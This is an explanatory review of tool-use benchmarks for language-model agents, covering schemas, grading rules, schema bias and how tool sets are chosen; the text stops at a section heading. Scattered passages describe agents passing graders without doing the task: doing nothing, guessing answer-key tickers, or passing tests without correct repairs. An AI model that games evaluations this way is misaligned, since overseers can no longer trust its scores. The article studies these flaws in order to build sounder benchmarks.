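# Tool-use benchmarks for language-model agents: how schemas, tool sets and grading rules shape what gets measured

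## What a tool-use benchmark consists of

A tool-use benchmark tests how well a language model completes tasks by calling software functions. The benchmark gives the model a request, such as "cancel my flight", and a list of functions it may call. It then runs the model's calls and grades the attempt, usually as a pass or fail. The model's score is the share of tasks it passes. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between models.

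Tool-use benchmarks date from about 2023. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) traces them to API-Bank, ToolBench and similar benchmarks, which mostly tested whether a model could select a function and fill in its arguments. Later benchmarks added databases that change as the model works, simulated customers who reply to it, and real online services.

### Tool calls and schemas

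A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to look up a booking or move money. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and gives values for its arguments. The software reads the request, runs the function, and adds the result to the model's input.

The model knows a function only through its tool schema, a machine-readable description of the function's name, purpose and arguments. Most schemas use JSON, a plain-text format for nested data. The one below comes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), by way of Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, with the wording shortened and the types put in their standard form:

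```json
{
  "name": "calc_binomial_probability",
  "description": "Probability of k successes in n trials.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "n": {"type": "integer", "description": "how many trials"},
      "k": {"type": "integer", "description": "how many successes"},
      "p": {"type": "number", "description": "chance of success in one trial"}
    },
    "required": ["n", "k", "p"]
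  }
}
```

The user in this task has a loaded die that lands on six 60 percent of the time, and wants to know the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. This call fits:

```json
{"name": "calc_binomial_probability",
 "arguments": {"n": 20, "k": 5, "p": 0.6}}
```

The function returns about 0.0013. If a model overlooked the remark about the die and used one sixth for `p`, its call would still fit the schema, with every argument present and of the right type. The function would then return 0.13, about a hundred times too high. A schema can rule out malformed calls, but whether a call is correct depends on the request.

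### From request to verdict

Most current benchmarks require more than one call. An agent here is a language model that keeps making calls and reading the results until it treats the task as finished, and an episode is one complete run of an agent on one task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes an episode at an airline's service desk.

Before the conversation begins, the benchmark loads a database of customers, flights and reservations. The agent receives a written policy and 13 functions, six of which change the database. A second language model plays the customer from a script the agent cannot see. The customer asks to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The agent calls `get_reservation_details`, which returns a basic economy ticket booked at 18:00 the previous day. The policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets and allows cancellation only within 24 hours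 of booking. It is now 15:00, 21 hours after booking, so the agent explains that it cannot change the flight but can cancel it and book another. The customer decides just to cancel, the agent calls `cancel_reservation`, and the function returns the booking with its status set to cancelled. The simulated customer then ends the conversation, and a program compares the database with the outcome the benchmark's designers recorded in advance.

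The agent has no access to that recorded outcome, which is called the reference solution. It can read the database only by calling functions, so it has to work without any data it fails to look up.

Vaghasiya and colleagues define a task by four components: a request, an initial state of the environment, a tool set (all the functions on offer) and an expected outcome. The initial state can matter as much as the request. Suppose a customer writes to an airline's agent, "Please cancel my ticket and refund me." In one version of the task, the booking record lists the ticket as refundable, the policy allows the agent to cancel it, and the expected outcome is a cancelled booking. In the other, the ticket is non-refundable, the policy forbids the agent to cancel it, and the expected outcome is an unchanged booking and a customer who has been told why. The two versions have the same request and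 tool set and differ in only one database field. If `cancel_reservation` works on either ticket, only the agent's reading of the record and the policy prevents a wrongful cancellation. In τ-bench, the functions enforce some of the policy's rules and leave others to the agent.

A harness and an evaluator turn a task into a score. The harness shows the model the request and the tools, runs the calls it makes, and records the episode. The evaluator, which may be an ordinary program or another language model, grades the recorded episode. Gorilla's official *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* package runs these steps as separate commands. `bfcl generate` saves a model's responses in a results folder, and `bfcl evaluate` grades them. A user can therefore correct a grading rule and regrade old episodes without running the model again.

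A fault in the harness or the evaluator can affect the final score more than the model's ability does, and the score alone doesn't reveal which of the two is at fault. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a case in which one model's BFCL score rose from 0.00 to 0.96 after a change only to the serving adapter, the code that carries messages between the model and the benchmark.

### Two conditions on a meaningful score

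A pass ought to mean that the agent has the skill in question. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, split that inference into two links:

> has the skill ⇔ completes the task ⇔ receives a pass

Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the skill the task targets. Outcome validity means that the evaluator returns a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. Each can fail in two ways. A task may have a shortcut that lets agents without the skill complete it, or an obstacle that no skill can overcome. An evaluator may pass a failed episode or fail a successful one.

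Task validity and outcome validity can fail independently. A cleaned set of τ-bench's airline tasks, which Princeton University hosts under the title *Benchmark*, leaves out requests that are impossible because they refer to past dates. If a customer wants a seat on a flight that left last week, no agent can book it. An evaluator that checks for the booking and returns a fail correctly records what happened, so outcome validity holds, but task validity does not because the fail has nothing to do with the agent's skill.

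Zhu and colleagues give SWE-bench Verified as the opposite case. It asks an agent to repair a reported bug in a program and then runs tests on the repair. The task requires exactly the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, but the tests can miss edge cases. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that agents could pass 5.2 percent of the tasks without a correct repair. They also found that OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, underestimated one agent's performance by 28 percentage points. Changes to websites had broken 13 of its 46 tasks in the Chrome browser, largely because the evaluators looked for page elements that were no longer there.

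Evaluator errors are not rare in tool-use benchmarks. Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts read 496 episodes from four benchmarks, and the experts' verdict differed from the official one in 92 of them (18.5 percent). The episodes came from only one model per benchmark, so the rate may differ for other models, which make different mistakes.

Some flaws can be classed as failures of either task validity or outcome validity. In the non-refundable ticket example, an agent that makes no calls and sends no message leaves the booking unchanged, as the reference solution requires, so an evaluator that checks only the booking passes it. If the task is just to leave the booking alone, the agent completed it without any skill, which is a failure of task validity. But if the agent also has to decline the request and tell the customer why, it passed without completing the task, and outcome validity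 has failed. Zhu and colleagues, who found that such an agent passed 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, classify the flaw as both. Treating it as a failure of outcome validity is more useful to a designer because it suggests a repair, which is to have the evaluator check what the agent told the customer.

### Three ways to pass

The two tickets also show that a pass can be evidence of different things. An agent can pass by doing the task, which means reading the booking, finding that the ticket is refundable and cancelling it. It can also pass by abstention, which means declining the request or asking for clarification instead of carrying it out, and telling the user so. Abstention is the correct result for the non-refundable ticket, and it requires just as much reading. Finally, an agent can pass without having grounds for what it did. The table gives the verdicts of an evaluator that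 checks only the final state of the booking.

| What the agent does | Refundable ticket | Non-refundable ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the booking, applies the policy, tells the customer | Cancels: pass | Declines: pass |
| Cancels at once, reading nothing | Pass without grounds | Fail |
| Declines at once, reading nothing | Fail | Pass without grounds |
| Makes no call and sends no message | Fail | Pass without grounds |

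Every blind strategy passes one version and fails the other. A benchmark with mostly refundable tickets would give too high a score to an agent that always acts, and mostly non-refundable tickets would do the same for an agent that never acts. The silent agent in the last row is not abstaining, because it tells the customer nothing. The agent that cancels without reading is guessing, which means acting on a tool, an argument or an answer without adequate grounds.

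Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full reward in τ-bench may not be sufficient for success, since an agent can process a return without the explicit confirmation the policy requires and still be marked correct. Liu and Han describe a BFCL dialogue in which the user orders a stock purchase without naming the stock. The model should ask which stock the user means. If it instead guesses the ticker that appears most often in the answer keys, it can still pass the item, because the scorer skips that turn.

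### What the main benchmarks ask of an agent

BFCL went live on 26 February 2024 as a test of single exchanges, in which the model reads a question and some schemas and either writes the call or calls that fit or recognises that none does. According to G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the project's code page, V2 (August 2024) added functions and requests contributed by companies, V3 (September 2024) added dialogues of several turns in simulated services, and V4 (17 July 2025), the current version, added web search and memory management. The evaluator checks the written call in some categories and the state of the simulated service in others. The benchmark's own paper, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), reports that the best models excel at single-turn calls but still struggle with memory and long tasks. The scoring has shifted towards these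 harder tasks. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, search and memory make up 40 percent of the overall score and multi-turn dialogues 30 percent, so 70 percent of it now rests on material that the first version did not contain.

τ-bench comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, and appeared in June 2024 with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent has to draw out what the customer wants, obey the policy and leave the database in the right state. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, passed about 61 percent of the retail tasks and 35 percent of the airline ones. It was also erratic. Yao and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, a figure they write pass^*k*, and for eight attempts at the retail tasks GPT-4o came in at about 25 percent.

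*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), which Sierra released on 11 June 2025, added a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too. The agent and customer act on the same simulated environment, and each has functions that the other lacks. To fix a faulty phone, the agent has to talk the customer through the steps. Agents performed significantly worse when they had to guide a user this way than when they worked without one.

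τ³-bench, of 18 March 2026, is the current version of the framework. It has 375 tasks in four domains, by the count in Harbor's *tau3-bench*. The new domain is banking, introduced by Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), where the agent must find the relevant rules, and sometimes the existence of a tool, in a collection of 698 documents. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* put the best model at about 25 percent there on release, and by May Barres reported 37.4 percent. The release also includes spoken versions of the older tasks, from Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, and corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The corrections did not catch everything, if *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation published that October, is right that unsolvable tasks remain in τ-bench after its revisions. The newest member of the family changes the job altogether: in Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues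 (2026), in *τ^τ-Bench*, the agent has to build a customer-service agent, which then faces simulated customers of its own.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which servers offer tools to language-model applications. One server might provide a calendar and another stock prices, and the application can discover and call the tools of both in the same way. An agent connected to many servers may have hundreds of tools, most of them useless for a given request. The MCP benchmarks test whether the agent can find the right ones.

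In August 2025, Mo, Chen and colleagues released LiveMCPBench, which has 95 everyday tasks, such as analysing a spreadsheet or searching for tickets, and gives the agent 70 servers with 527 tools. The agent has to search these tools for the ones it needs, and a language model judges whether it completed the task. They attribute nearly half of all failures to the search for tools.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 tasks that draw on 220 tools from 36 real servers. Half of the tasks are public and the rest are private. Each task gives the agent 6 to 37 tools, of which it needs 2 to 8, and the request doesn't name any of them. A judge model compares the agent's final answer with a list of factual claims that a correct answer should contain, and the agent passes if its answer covers at least three quarters of them. The tool calls it made to reach the answer don't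 affect the grade. The best of the 20 models tested, Meta's Muse Spark, passed 82.2 percent of the tasks.

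## How the tools are described to the model

Each of these benchmarks gives every model the same schemas, but its designers could have written them differently. An airline's agent might have one function that makes any change to a booking, or separate functions for changing the date, the seat and the baggage. Both designs can leave the database in the same state. If a model performs better with one design than the other, its score partly measures how well the model fits the design the benchmark uses.

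Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*. They wrote up to 31 alternative versions of the schemas for one set of tools and gave eleven models the same tasks under different versions. They call the resulting variation in success "schema bias".

### One action in four forms

One function in their tests, `set_thermostat`, takes a zone, a mode and a temperature. Suppose the user asks to heat the upstairs to 21 degrees. The listing shows the call that the original schema requires, followed by the calls that three rewritten schemas require.

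```text
Original
  set_thermostat {"zone": "upstairs", "mode": "heat", "temperature": 21}

Merged
  execute {"operation": "set_thermostat",
           "set_thermostat::zone": "upstairs",
           "set_thermostat::mode": "heat",
           "set_thermostat::temperature": 21}

Split by mode
  set_thermostat_mode_heat {"zone": "upstairs", "temperature": 21}

Transaction
  begin_set_thermostat {}                     (returns the identifier "t1")
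  set_set_thermostat_zone {"txn_id": "t1", "zone": "upstairs"}
  set_set_thermostat_mode {"txn_id": "t1", "mode": "heat"}
  set_set_thermostat_temperature {"txn_id": "t1", "temperature": 21}
  commit_set_thermostat {"txn_id": "t1"}
```

All four versions have the same effect on the thermostat. In the merged version, `execute` replaces all 13 heating functions, and the model passes the name of the one to run as an argument. In the split version, each mode has its own function. In the transaction version, no change takes effect until the last call, and the model has to pass the identifier from the first call to every later one.

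Liu and colleagues use nine such rewriting operators in three families. One family regroups the functions, another changes how a single function looks, and the last spreads one action over several calls. The table shows how Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), did under a version of each. It passed 77 percent of the tasks under the original schema.

| Family | Operator | What changes | Qwen3-4B |
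|---|---|---|---|
| Regrouping | Merge | One function replaces all those in a domain | 36% |
| | Split | Each allowed value of an argument gets its own function | 76% |
| Single function | Nest | Arguments sit inside an extra object | 77% |
| | Rename | Function names gain a prefix | 70% |
| | Strip descriptions | Only names and types remain | 78% |
| | Reorder | Arguments appear in a different order | 78% |
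| Several calls | Transaction | The agent opens, fills in and commits each action | 28% |
| | Reference resolution | The agent first exchanges a value for a reference to it | 77% |
| | Schema discovery | The agent has to look up functions and arguments before calling them | 7% |

The drop in the renamed version has little to do with the new names. That version offered the model all 168 of the test's functions at once, and the score was 71 percent when the same long list kept its original names.

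The comparison is only fair if the schemas are equivalent, so the framework checks each one before any model uses it. Every task has a reference solution written with the original functions. The framework translates this solution into the calls a rewritten schema requires, runs them, and identifies which original actions they performed. The schema passes only if those actions match the reference solution. About 50,000 of these checks exposed three faults in the rewriting code before the evaluation began. The checks establish that every task has a solution under every schema, though some schemas make that solution longer.

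### What the rewrites cost

The tasks cover 12 synthetic domains modelled on real devices and websites, such as home heating, in-car controls and calendars. Of the 2,748 requests, 585 need one call, 1,747 need several independent actions, and 416 need a series of actions that depend on each other. An agent succeeds only if its actions, translated back into the original functions, match the reference solution exactly. The environment rejects any call that breaks the current schema and returns an error, so the agent can try again. Nine open-weight models ran under all 32 schemas, including the original. Two closed models, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, ran under 13 of them.

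Merging all the functions in a domain lowered success by a median of 19 points across the nine open-weight models. Splitting them lowered it only slightly, even when this produced ten times as many functions. Success also depended on which functions shared a tool. When Liu and colleagues packed all 168 functions into 12 merged tools with uninformative names, Llama-3.1-8B passed 60 percent of the tasks if they grouped related functions together and 14 percent if they grouped them at random.

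The transaction and schema-discovery versions lowered scores the most, and several of the older models fell close to zero. The extra calls could explain part of the drop. A transaction turns one call into four or five. If each were as likely to fail as an original call, and errors were independent, Qwen3-4B's 77 percent would fall to between 0.77⁵ (27 percent) and 0.77⁴ (35 percent). Its actual score was 28 percent. But length can't explain its 7 percent under schema discovery, which adds only a lookup before the first call to each group of functions. Extra calls also don't always lower scores. The two Qwen3.5 models, the newest open-weight ones in the test, scored between 75 and 84 percent under both protocols, and models that could handle reference resolution did at least as well with it as without.

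The closed models had different weaknesses. Switching between equivalent schemas changed each model's score by 32 points. But these models did worst when the schema exposed a large catalogue of functions, and did better with the multi-call protocols.

For a leaderboard, the more serious problem is that schemas can reorder the models. A merged tool can take its arguments in several layouts. The flat layout is the one in the listing above. The nested layout puts all the arguments in one shared object, as requests in MCP do. In the union layout, each function has its own object and the model chooses a function by filling in one of them. These are approximate success rates for four of the models:

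| Model | Original | Merged, flat | Merged, nested | Merged, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 36% | 32% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | 75% | 43% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | 83% | 20% | 82% |

Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-4B score nearly the same on the original schema, but Gemma is 36 points behind with the flat layout and 73 points ahead with the union layout. Qwen3.5-27B falls from first place to last under the nested layout. Readers can't infer these differences from a benchmark that publishes results for only one of these schemas.

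Liu and colleagues then rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks, including BFCL, τ²-bench and MCP-Atlas, and tested Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3-4B on them. Merging cut Qwen3.5-27B's score from 73 to 6 percent on BFCL's multi-turn dialogues and from 47 to 17 percent on τ²-bench's retail tasks. On the synthetic tasks, where the model could read an error message and retry, merging had lowered its score by only 1 point. The existing benchmarks' software dropped invalid calls without reporting an error, so the larger losses may overstate the effect of merging in a system that does report errors.

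In one exception, merging raised Qwen3-4B's score on τ²-bench's airline tasks from 26 to 40 percent. With only 50 tasks, this could be chance, but the model may also have passed some tasks by failing to act. An agent whose calls are all lost does almost nothing, and Zhu and colleagues found that doing nothing was enough to pass 38 percent of the original airline tasks.

### Right action, wrong form

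In some of the failed calls, the model picked the correct action but wrote it in a form the schema doesn't allow, which Liu and colleagues call a schema-form failure. Under the merged schema, the only function is `execute`, and `set_thermostat` is one of its listed operations. Several models called `set_thermostat` directly, and the environment rejected the call even though its meaning was clear.

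To isolate these failures, they reran every schema, changing only one rule so that the environment carried out any call that broke the schema but still translated into an original action. The resulting rise in success is the part of the loss that was due to form.

Merging had lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's score by 70 points, and accepting the malformed calls restored 69 of them. Qwen3-4B regained 38 of the 41 points it had lost. Gemma-4-12B regained almost nothing, because it had been retrying or asking for clarification until it ran out of turns. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma had both scored below 10 percent under this schema, so they would have looked equally incapable on a benchmark. But a developer could fix most of Qwen3-30B-A3B's failures with a few lines of code that translate its calls, and that code would not help Gemma.

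Executing malformed calls didn't always raise scores. Under one schema, Qwen2.5-14B scored 13 points lower when the environment executed its malformed calls than when it rejected them, presumably because a rejection gives the model a chance to revise the call.

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, found a similar pattern on 200 single-turn BFCL items. After they renamed parameters, put outdated examples in the descriptions and added distractor tools, Qwen3.5-9B failed 45 items it had previously solved. In a separate test, the distractor tools did most of the harm. A simple checking program could detect that the call was invalid or incomplete in all 45 failures. When they showed the model the errors the checker reported and let it try again, it fixed 33. Repeating the original prompt without the errors hardly improved the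 score. Not all 45 failures were strictly schema-form failures, since some of the calls named no tool and so gave no sign of which action the model intended.

A single word in a tool call's format can determine whether the call passes. A tool call normally gives the function's name under the key `name`. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) reports that, in its BFCL setup, the standard scorer fails a call that uses the key `function` instead, even when the arguments are correct. A model that learns to write `name` will improve its score without getting any better at choosing functions.

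### What training repairs

If a model's difficulty lies in the form of its calls, training should be able to fix it. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, and with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts the tasks and is rewarded for success. Both methods used the same 2,000 requests, either under the original schema alone or under a rotation of seven schemas.

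Reinforcement learning under the original schema raised the model's score on that schema from 77 to 82 percent but left most of the schema bias in place. The trained model scored 47 percent with merged tools, 30 percent with transactions and 13 percent with schema discovery. Reinforcement learning on the seven-schema rotation raised these three scores to 79, 62 and 75 percent and still improved the score under the original schema. Supervised fine-tuning on the rotation also improved the scores on the hard schemas, but it lowered the score under the original schema by 8 points.

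The improvement did not extend far beyond the schemas in the training data. In a further experiment with supervised fine-tuning, success rose by 14.6 points on the kinds of rewrite the model had trained on and by 8.8 points on new combinations of them, but fell by 2.4 points on new kinds of rewrite. On the four existing benchmarks, the model trained by reinforcement learning gained an average of 3 points under the schemas it had trained on and 0.3 points under the others.

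*One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) explains why more training doesn't necessarily teach a model to read schemas. A model trained with a weather tool that is always called `forecast` can learn to read the tool's description, or it can learn to call `forecast` whenever a question is about the weather. Both produce the same calls and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour reading the description. Adding more schemas to the training data rules out some shortcuts, but others may remain.

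Their remedy replaces the tool names with neutral identifiers such as `function_01` and shows the model each training task under two versions of the interface. They know which tools correspond across the two versions, and they add a penalty that grows with the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to corresponding tools. In their tests, kinds of change that the model hadn't met in training reduced an ordinarily trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25 percent, and the penalty recovered 10.5 percent. That is more than training on varied schemas alone recovered, but less than half of the loss.

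### Names and descriptions

Most of the text in a schema is names and descriptions, and the evidence on how much they matter looks contradictory. Besides the tests by Liu and colleagues, the main evidence comes from *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025), which turns questions about real databases into tool-use tasks in three versions. SLOT offers seven general functions, such as `filter_data` and `sort_data`. SEL turns the possible values of some arguments into separate functions, much as the split operator does. REST has a dedicated function for each question, so one call is enough.

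| Tasks | What the researchers removed | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tasks (Liu and colleagues) | Descriptions | At most 4 points for any of nine models |
| BFCL multi-turn (Liu and colleagues) | Descriptions | −23 points for Qwen3.5-27B, −10 for Qwen3-4B |
| Synthetic tasks (Liu and colleagues) | Function names | −27 points for Qwen2.5-7B, at most 3 for the others |
| REST (Elder and colleagues) | Function and argument names | A drop of about 3 percent |
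| SLOT and SEL (Elder and colleagues) | Function and argument names | A fall to nearly zero |

The results make sense if names and descriptions are partly interchangeable, so that a model can do without one as long as it has the other. The description of `set_thermostat`, for example, is "Set a zone thermostat mode and target temperature", which adds little to its name and three arguments. Two thirds of the arguments in the synthetic tasks also list their allowed values, such as "heat" and "cool", which remain when the descriptions are removed. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger loss on BFCL to tools that rely on their descriptions.

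The same reasoning applies to REST, where a typical description is "Get free meal count ratio for a given county." That is enough to identify the function even if its name is `FUNC_12`. The SLOT and SEL functions do general jobs such as sorting a table, and Elder and colleagues think this makes their descriptions harder to interpret. The number of calls probably matters too, because a SLOT or SEL question takes nearly three on average and one wrong choice can spoil the sequence.

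The drop to nearly zero is also smaller than it sounds, because even with the original names the best agent completed only 15 percent of the SLOT tasks and 17 percent of the SEL tasks, against 50 percent for REST. The opaque names therefore can't have lowered any agent's score on SLOT or SEL by more than 17 points. Elder and colleagues also hid the argument names, which Liu and colleagues left unchanged, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable.

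Small models seem to depend more on tool names than large ones do. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the loss from opaque function names fell from 27 points at 7 billion parameters to 3 at 14 billion, and disappeared at 32 billion. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) similarly finds that small models choose tools mainly by name, and that a plausible name helps less than one that matches the conventions in the model's training data. A benchmark that uses conventional names will therefore overstate how well these models use tools.

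### Native calls and calls in plain text

The harness can deliver the schemas in two ways. In native function calling, it passes them through a dedicated channel, and the model writes its calls in a format it learned in training. In what BFCL calls prompt mode, the harness pastes the schemas into the model's instructions as ordinary text and extracts the calls from the model's reply. The same model can have a score for each mode, and BFCL marks the native entries with the suffix "-FC".

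The gap between the modes can be large, and either mode can score higher. *MCPVerse* (2025), a benchmark of tools from MCP servers, reports that Claude Sonnet 4's score fell in prompt mode from 62 to 36 percent on the easier setting and from 62 to 15 percent on the harder one. The paper attributes the model's frequent hallucinations to a mismatch between the prompt's template and the one used in its training. DeepSeek-V3 lost only 1 point on the easier setting and Qwen3-235B gained 5, but both did worse in prompt mode on the harder one.

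Other studies favour plain text. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) replaced JSON calls with natural-language ones and raised accuracy by 18.4 points across 10 models. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) finds that small reasoning models choose tools more accurately from ordinary instructions, and suggests that rigid JSON formats cause errors.

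*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) ran BFCL in both prompt and native mode. Two small Llama models did better in prompt mode throughout. GPT-5 nano did better in prompt mode on single-turn tasks and much better in native mode on multi-turn ones. The single-turn result seems to come from a grading rule, because GPT-5 nano sometimes solved simple arithmetic problems without calling the function, and BFCL counts that as a failure. The study reports each model's score from its better mode, which is reasonable but makes the scores hard to compare with those from a study that used only one mode.

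BFCL V4 includes a test of this kind of dependence, which Gorilla calls format sensitivity. But the result doesn't count towards the overall score, according to *bfcl guide*, an independent guide to the benchmark. A model could therefore be very sensitive to format and still rank highly. The version EvalScope distributes mentions format handling in its overview but has no subset for it. The benchmark's code also limits which formats researchers can try. *Notation Matters* (2026) tested more compact notations on BFCL, but on multi-turn tasks it could change only the input, because the evaluator for those tasks accepts only Python-style calls.

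### Whether following a schema is part of the skill

Arguably, none of this is bias. An agent in real use meets tools it has never seen, written by developers who haven't consulted its training data. If `execute` is the only function available, a call to `set_thermostat` fails in practice as well as in the benchmark. Elder and colleagues likewise treat badly formatted output as a real deployment failure. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the newest open models made almost no schema-form errors, which suggests that models can get better at following schemas.

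There is also some evidence that following a schema is a distinct skill from working out the right values to put in it. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) rewrote the arguments of familiar tools, for example by splitting a date into three numbers or replacing Celsius with Fahrenheit. It then tested EscapeGuard, a method for making models attend to the schema. Wrong tool choices fell by 14 to 16 percentage points and schema violations by about 9, but wrong values fell by less than 1.

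The objection is right that following schemas is a skill, but a benchmark with one schema measures it poorly, because it can't distinguish a model that reads schemas well from one that happens to know this schema's conventions. The skill also doesn't seem to be a single general ability. Models tend to differ in which layouts they find hard, Gemma-4-12B scored 0 percent with one layout of a merged tool and 76 percent with another, and training on some kinds of schema did little for others. Adding one sentence that explained the calling convention raised Qwen3-4B's score by 28 points with merged tools and 45 with schema discovery. A deficit that one sentence can largely remove is real, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can plan and carry out a task.

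Whether schema-form failures make a benchmark invalid therefore depends on what its designers claim to measure. If they claim to measure the ability to operate unfamiliar tools, these failures belong in the score, and the benchmark should include several unfamiliar schemas. If they claim to measure whether a model chooses the right action, an awkward schema adds an unrelated obstacle and reduces task validity. The designers can then report a second score that accepts any call that clearly translates into the required form.

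Models' performance also depends on more than the schemas. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), models passed 98 percent of the undisturbed tasks on average but only about 46 percent when the tools' outputs were corrupted or incomplete. Their pass rate fell less when the tools' interface changed.

Liu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report results over a small set of equivalent schemas. This needn't multiply the amount of testing, because the schemas can be compared on a sample of tasks. They measured how well a sample reproduces the full ranking of schemas for a given model, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the two orders are identical. The correlation was 0.72 with 36 tasks, 0.81 with 100, and 0.92 with 800. It was 0.57 or below with simple test instructions generated from the schema itself. Qwen3-4B followed the transaction protocol on 97 percent of those isolated instructions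 but passed only 28 percent of the real tasks, so the sample has to come from the benchmark's own tasks.

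## Which tools the agent is offered

A benchmark's designers write the schemas and decide which ones the agent sees. Suppose a user asks for the area of a triangle. If the agent has only one function, `calculate_triangle_area`, a failure means that it filled in the arguments incorrectly or made no call. If the agent has 99 other functions to choose from, a failure can also mean that it chose the wrong one.

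### Four kinds of tool set

A distractor is a tool that the agent is offered but doesn't need for the task. The skills an agent needs to pass depend on whether the tool list includes distractors and whether it includes the tools the task requires.

| What the agent sees | Skill this adds to the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the needed tools | Filling in arguments | BFCL's Simple category |
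| The needed tools among distractors | Selecting | BFCL's Multiple category, MCP-Atlas |
| A way to search a large catalogue | Retrieving | LiveMCPBench |
| A set that lacks a needed tool | Noticing the absence | BFCL items that no offered function fits |

BFCL's Simple and Multiple categories both require a single call, but Multiple offers several functions to choose from. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) reports both scores for a range of small models. Qwen3-8B scored 95.5 percent on Simple and 96 percent on Multiple, and Qwen3-1.7B scored about 92 percent on each. The two categories contain different requests, so the comparison is loose, but choosing among a few functions seems to add little difficulty for these models.

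The instructions can also rule a skill out. In *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026), the model has to choose exactly one of the visible tools at each step, so it has no way to report that none of them fits. (Whether a task with a missing tool still counts as solvable is a separate problem.)

### The odds of a blind choice

An agent that picks one of *n* tools at random is right with probability 1/*n*, which is 25 percent for four tools and 1 percent for 100. If a task needs *r* particular tools and the agent picks *r* at random, its chance of picking the right set is one divided by the number of ways to choose *r* tools from *n*. That is 1 in 15 for two tools out of six, and about 1 in 39 million for eight out of 37.

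These odds hold for a single attempt. An agent that can try a different tool on each of *t* turns reaches the right one with probability *t*/*n*. Elder and colleagues gave their agents 10 turns, so with 12 tools on offer, blind trial and error would reach the right tool 83 percent of the time. The agent would still have to fill in the tool's arguments and recognise the correct result.

Chance also inflates the scores of search systems, which cut a large catalogue down to a shortlist for the model. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, give the probability that a random shortlist of *K* tools, from a catalogue of *N* with *R* useful ones, contains at least one useful tool:

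> P = 1 − C(*N* − *R*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 58 tools, four of them useful, a random shortlist of 10 contains at least one useful tool 54 percent of the time, and a shortlist of 20 does 83 percent of the time. When only one tool is useful, the formula reduces to *K*/*N*.

Repantis and colleagues tested this on BFCL's Simple requests, after pooling their 370 functions into one catalogue. A shortlist of 50 functions contained the right one for 90.8 percent of the requests. A method that adjusted the shortlist's length to each request reached 90.3 percent with an average of about seven functions. A random shortlist would contain the right function for 13.5 percent of requests with 50 functions and 2 percent with seven, so the second result is much stronger than the first.

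Random choice is also a weak baseline, because many requests share words with the right tool's description. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, ranked the right function first among the 370 for 60 percent of the requests, compared with 0.3 percent by chance. A model could therefore often choose the right function on these items with little more than word matching.

### Near-duplicates

The pooled catalogue also contains functions that word matching can't separate, such as `calc_area_triangle`, `calculate_triangle_area` and `calculate_area`. An agent that only matched the topic of the triangle request would narrow 370 functions to these three, then have a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly. Adding 300 weather functions wouldn't change those odds, but adding one more triangle function would lower them to one in four. The length of the list is therefore a poor measure of how hard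 the choice is.

If the three functions all return the correct area, any of them completes the task. But each request in the pooled catalogue has only one recorded answer, so an agent can only guess which of the three it is. An evaluator that compares function names would produce false fails, marking some successful episodes as failures.

*Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. Each of its tool sets has four tools, the right one and three distractors with similar descriptions, and the designers drop any distractor that could complete the task in the current state. The remaining distractors are tools whose preconditions aren't met, so the agent may have to check the environment's state as well as read the descriptions. An evaluator that checks only the result, as MCP-Atlas does, avoids the problem without filtering.

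Near-duplicate tools also occur without pooling. *JTPRO* (2026) examined 500 tools from ToolACE, a tool-use dataset, and found that 109 of them fell into 37 groups that each shared a name prefix, such as `get_page_`.

### Changing the tools and keeping the tasks

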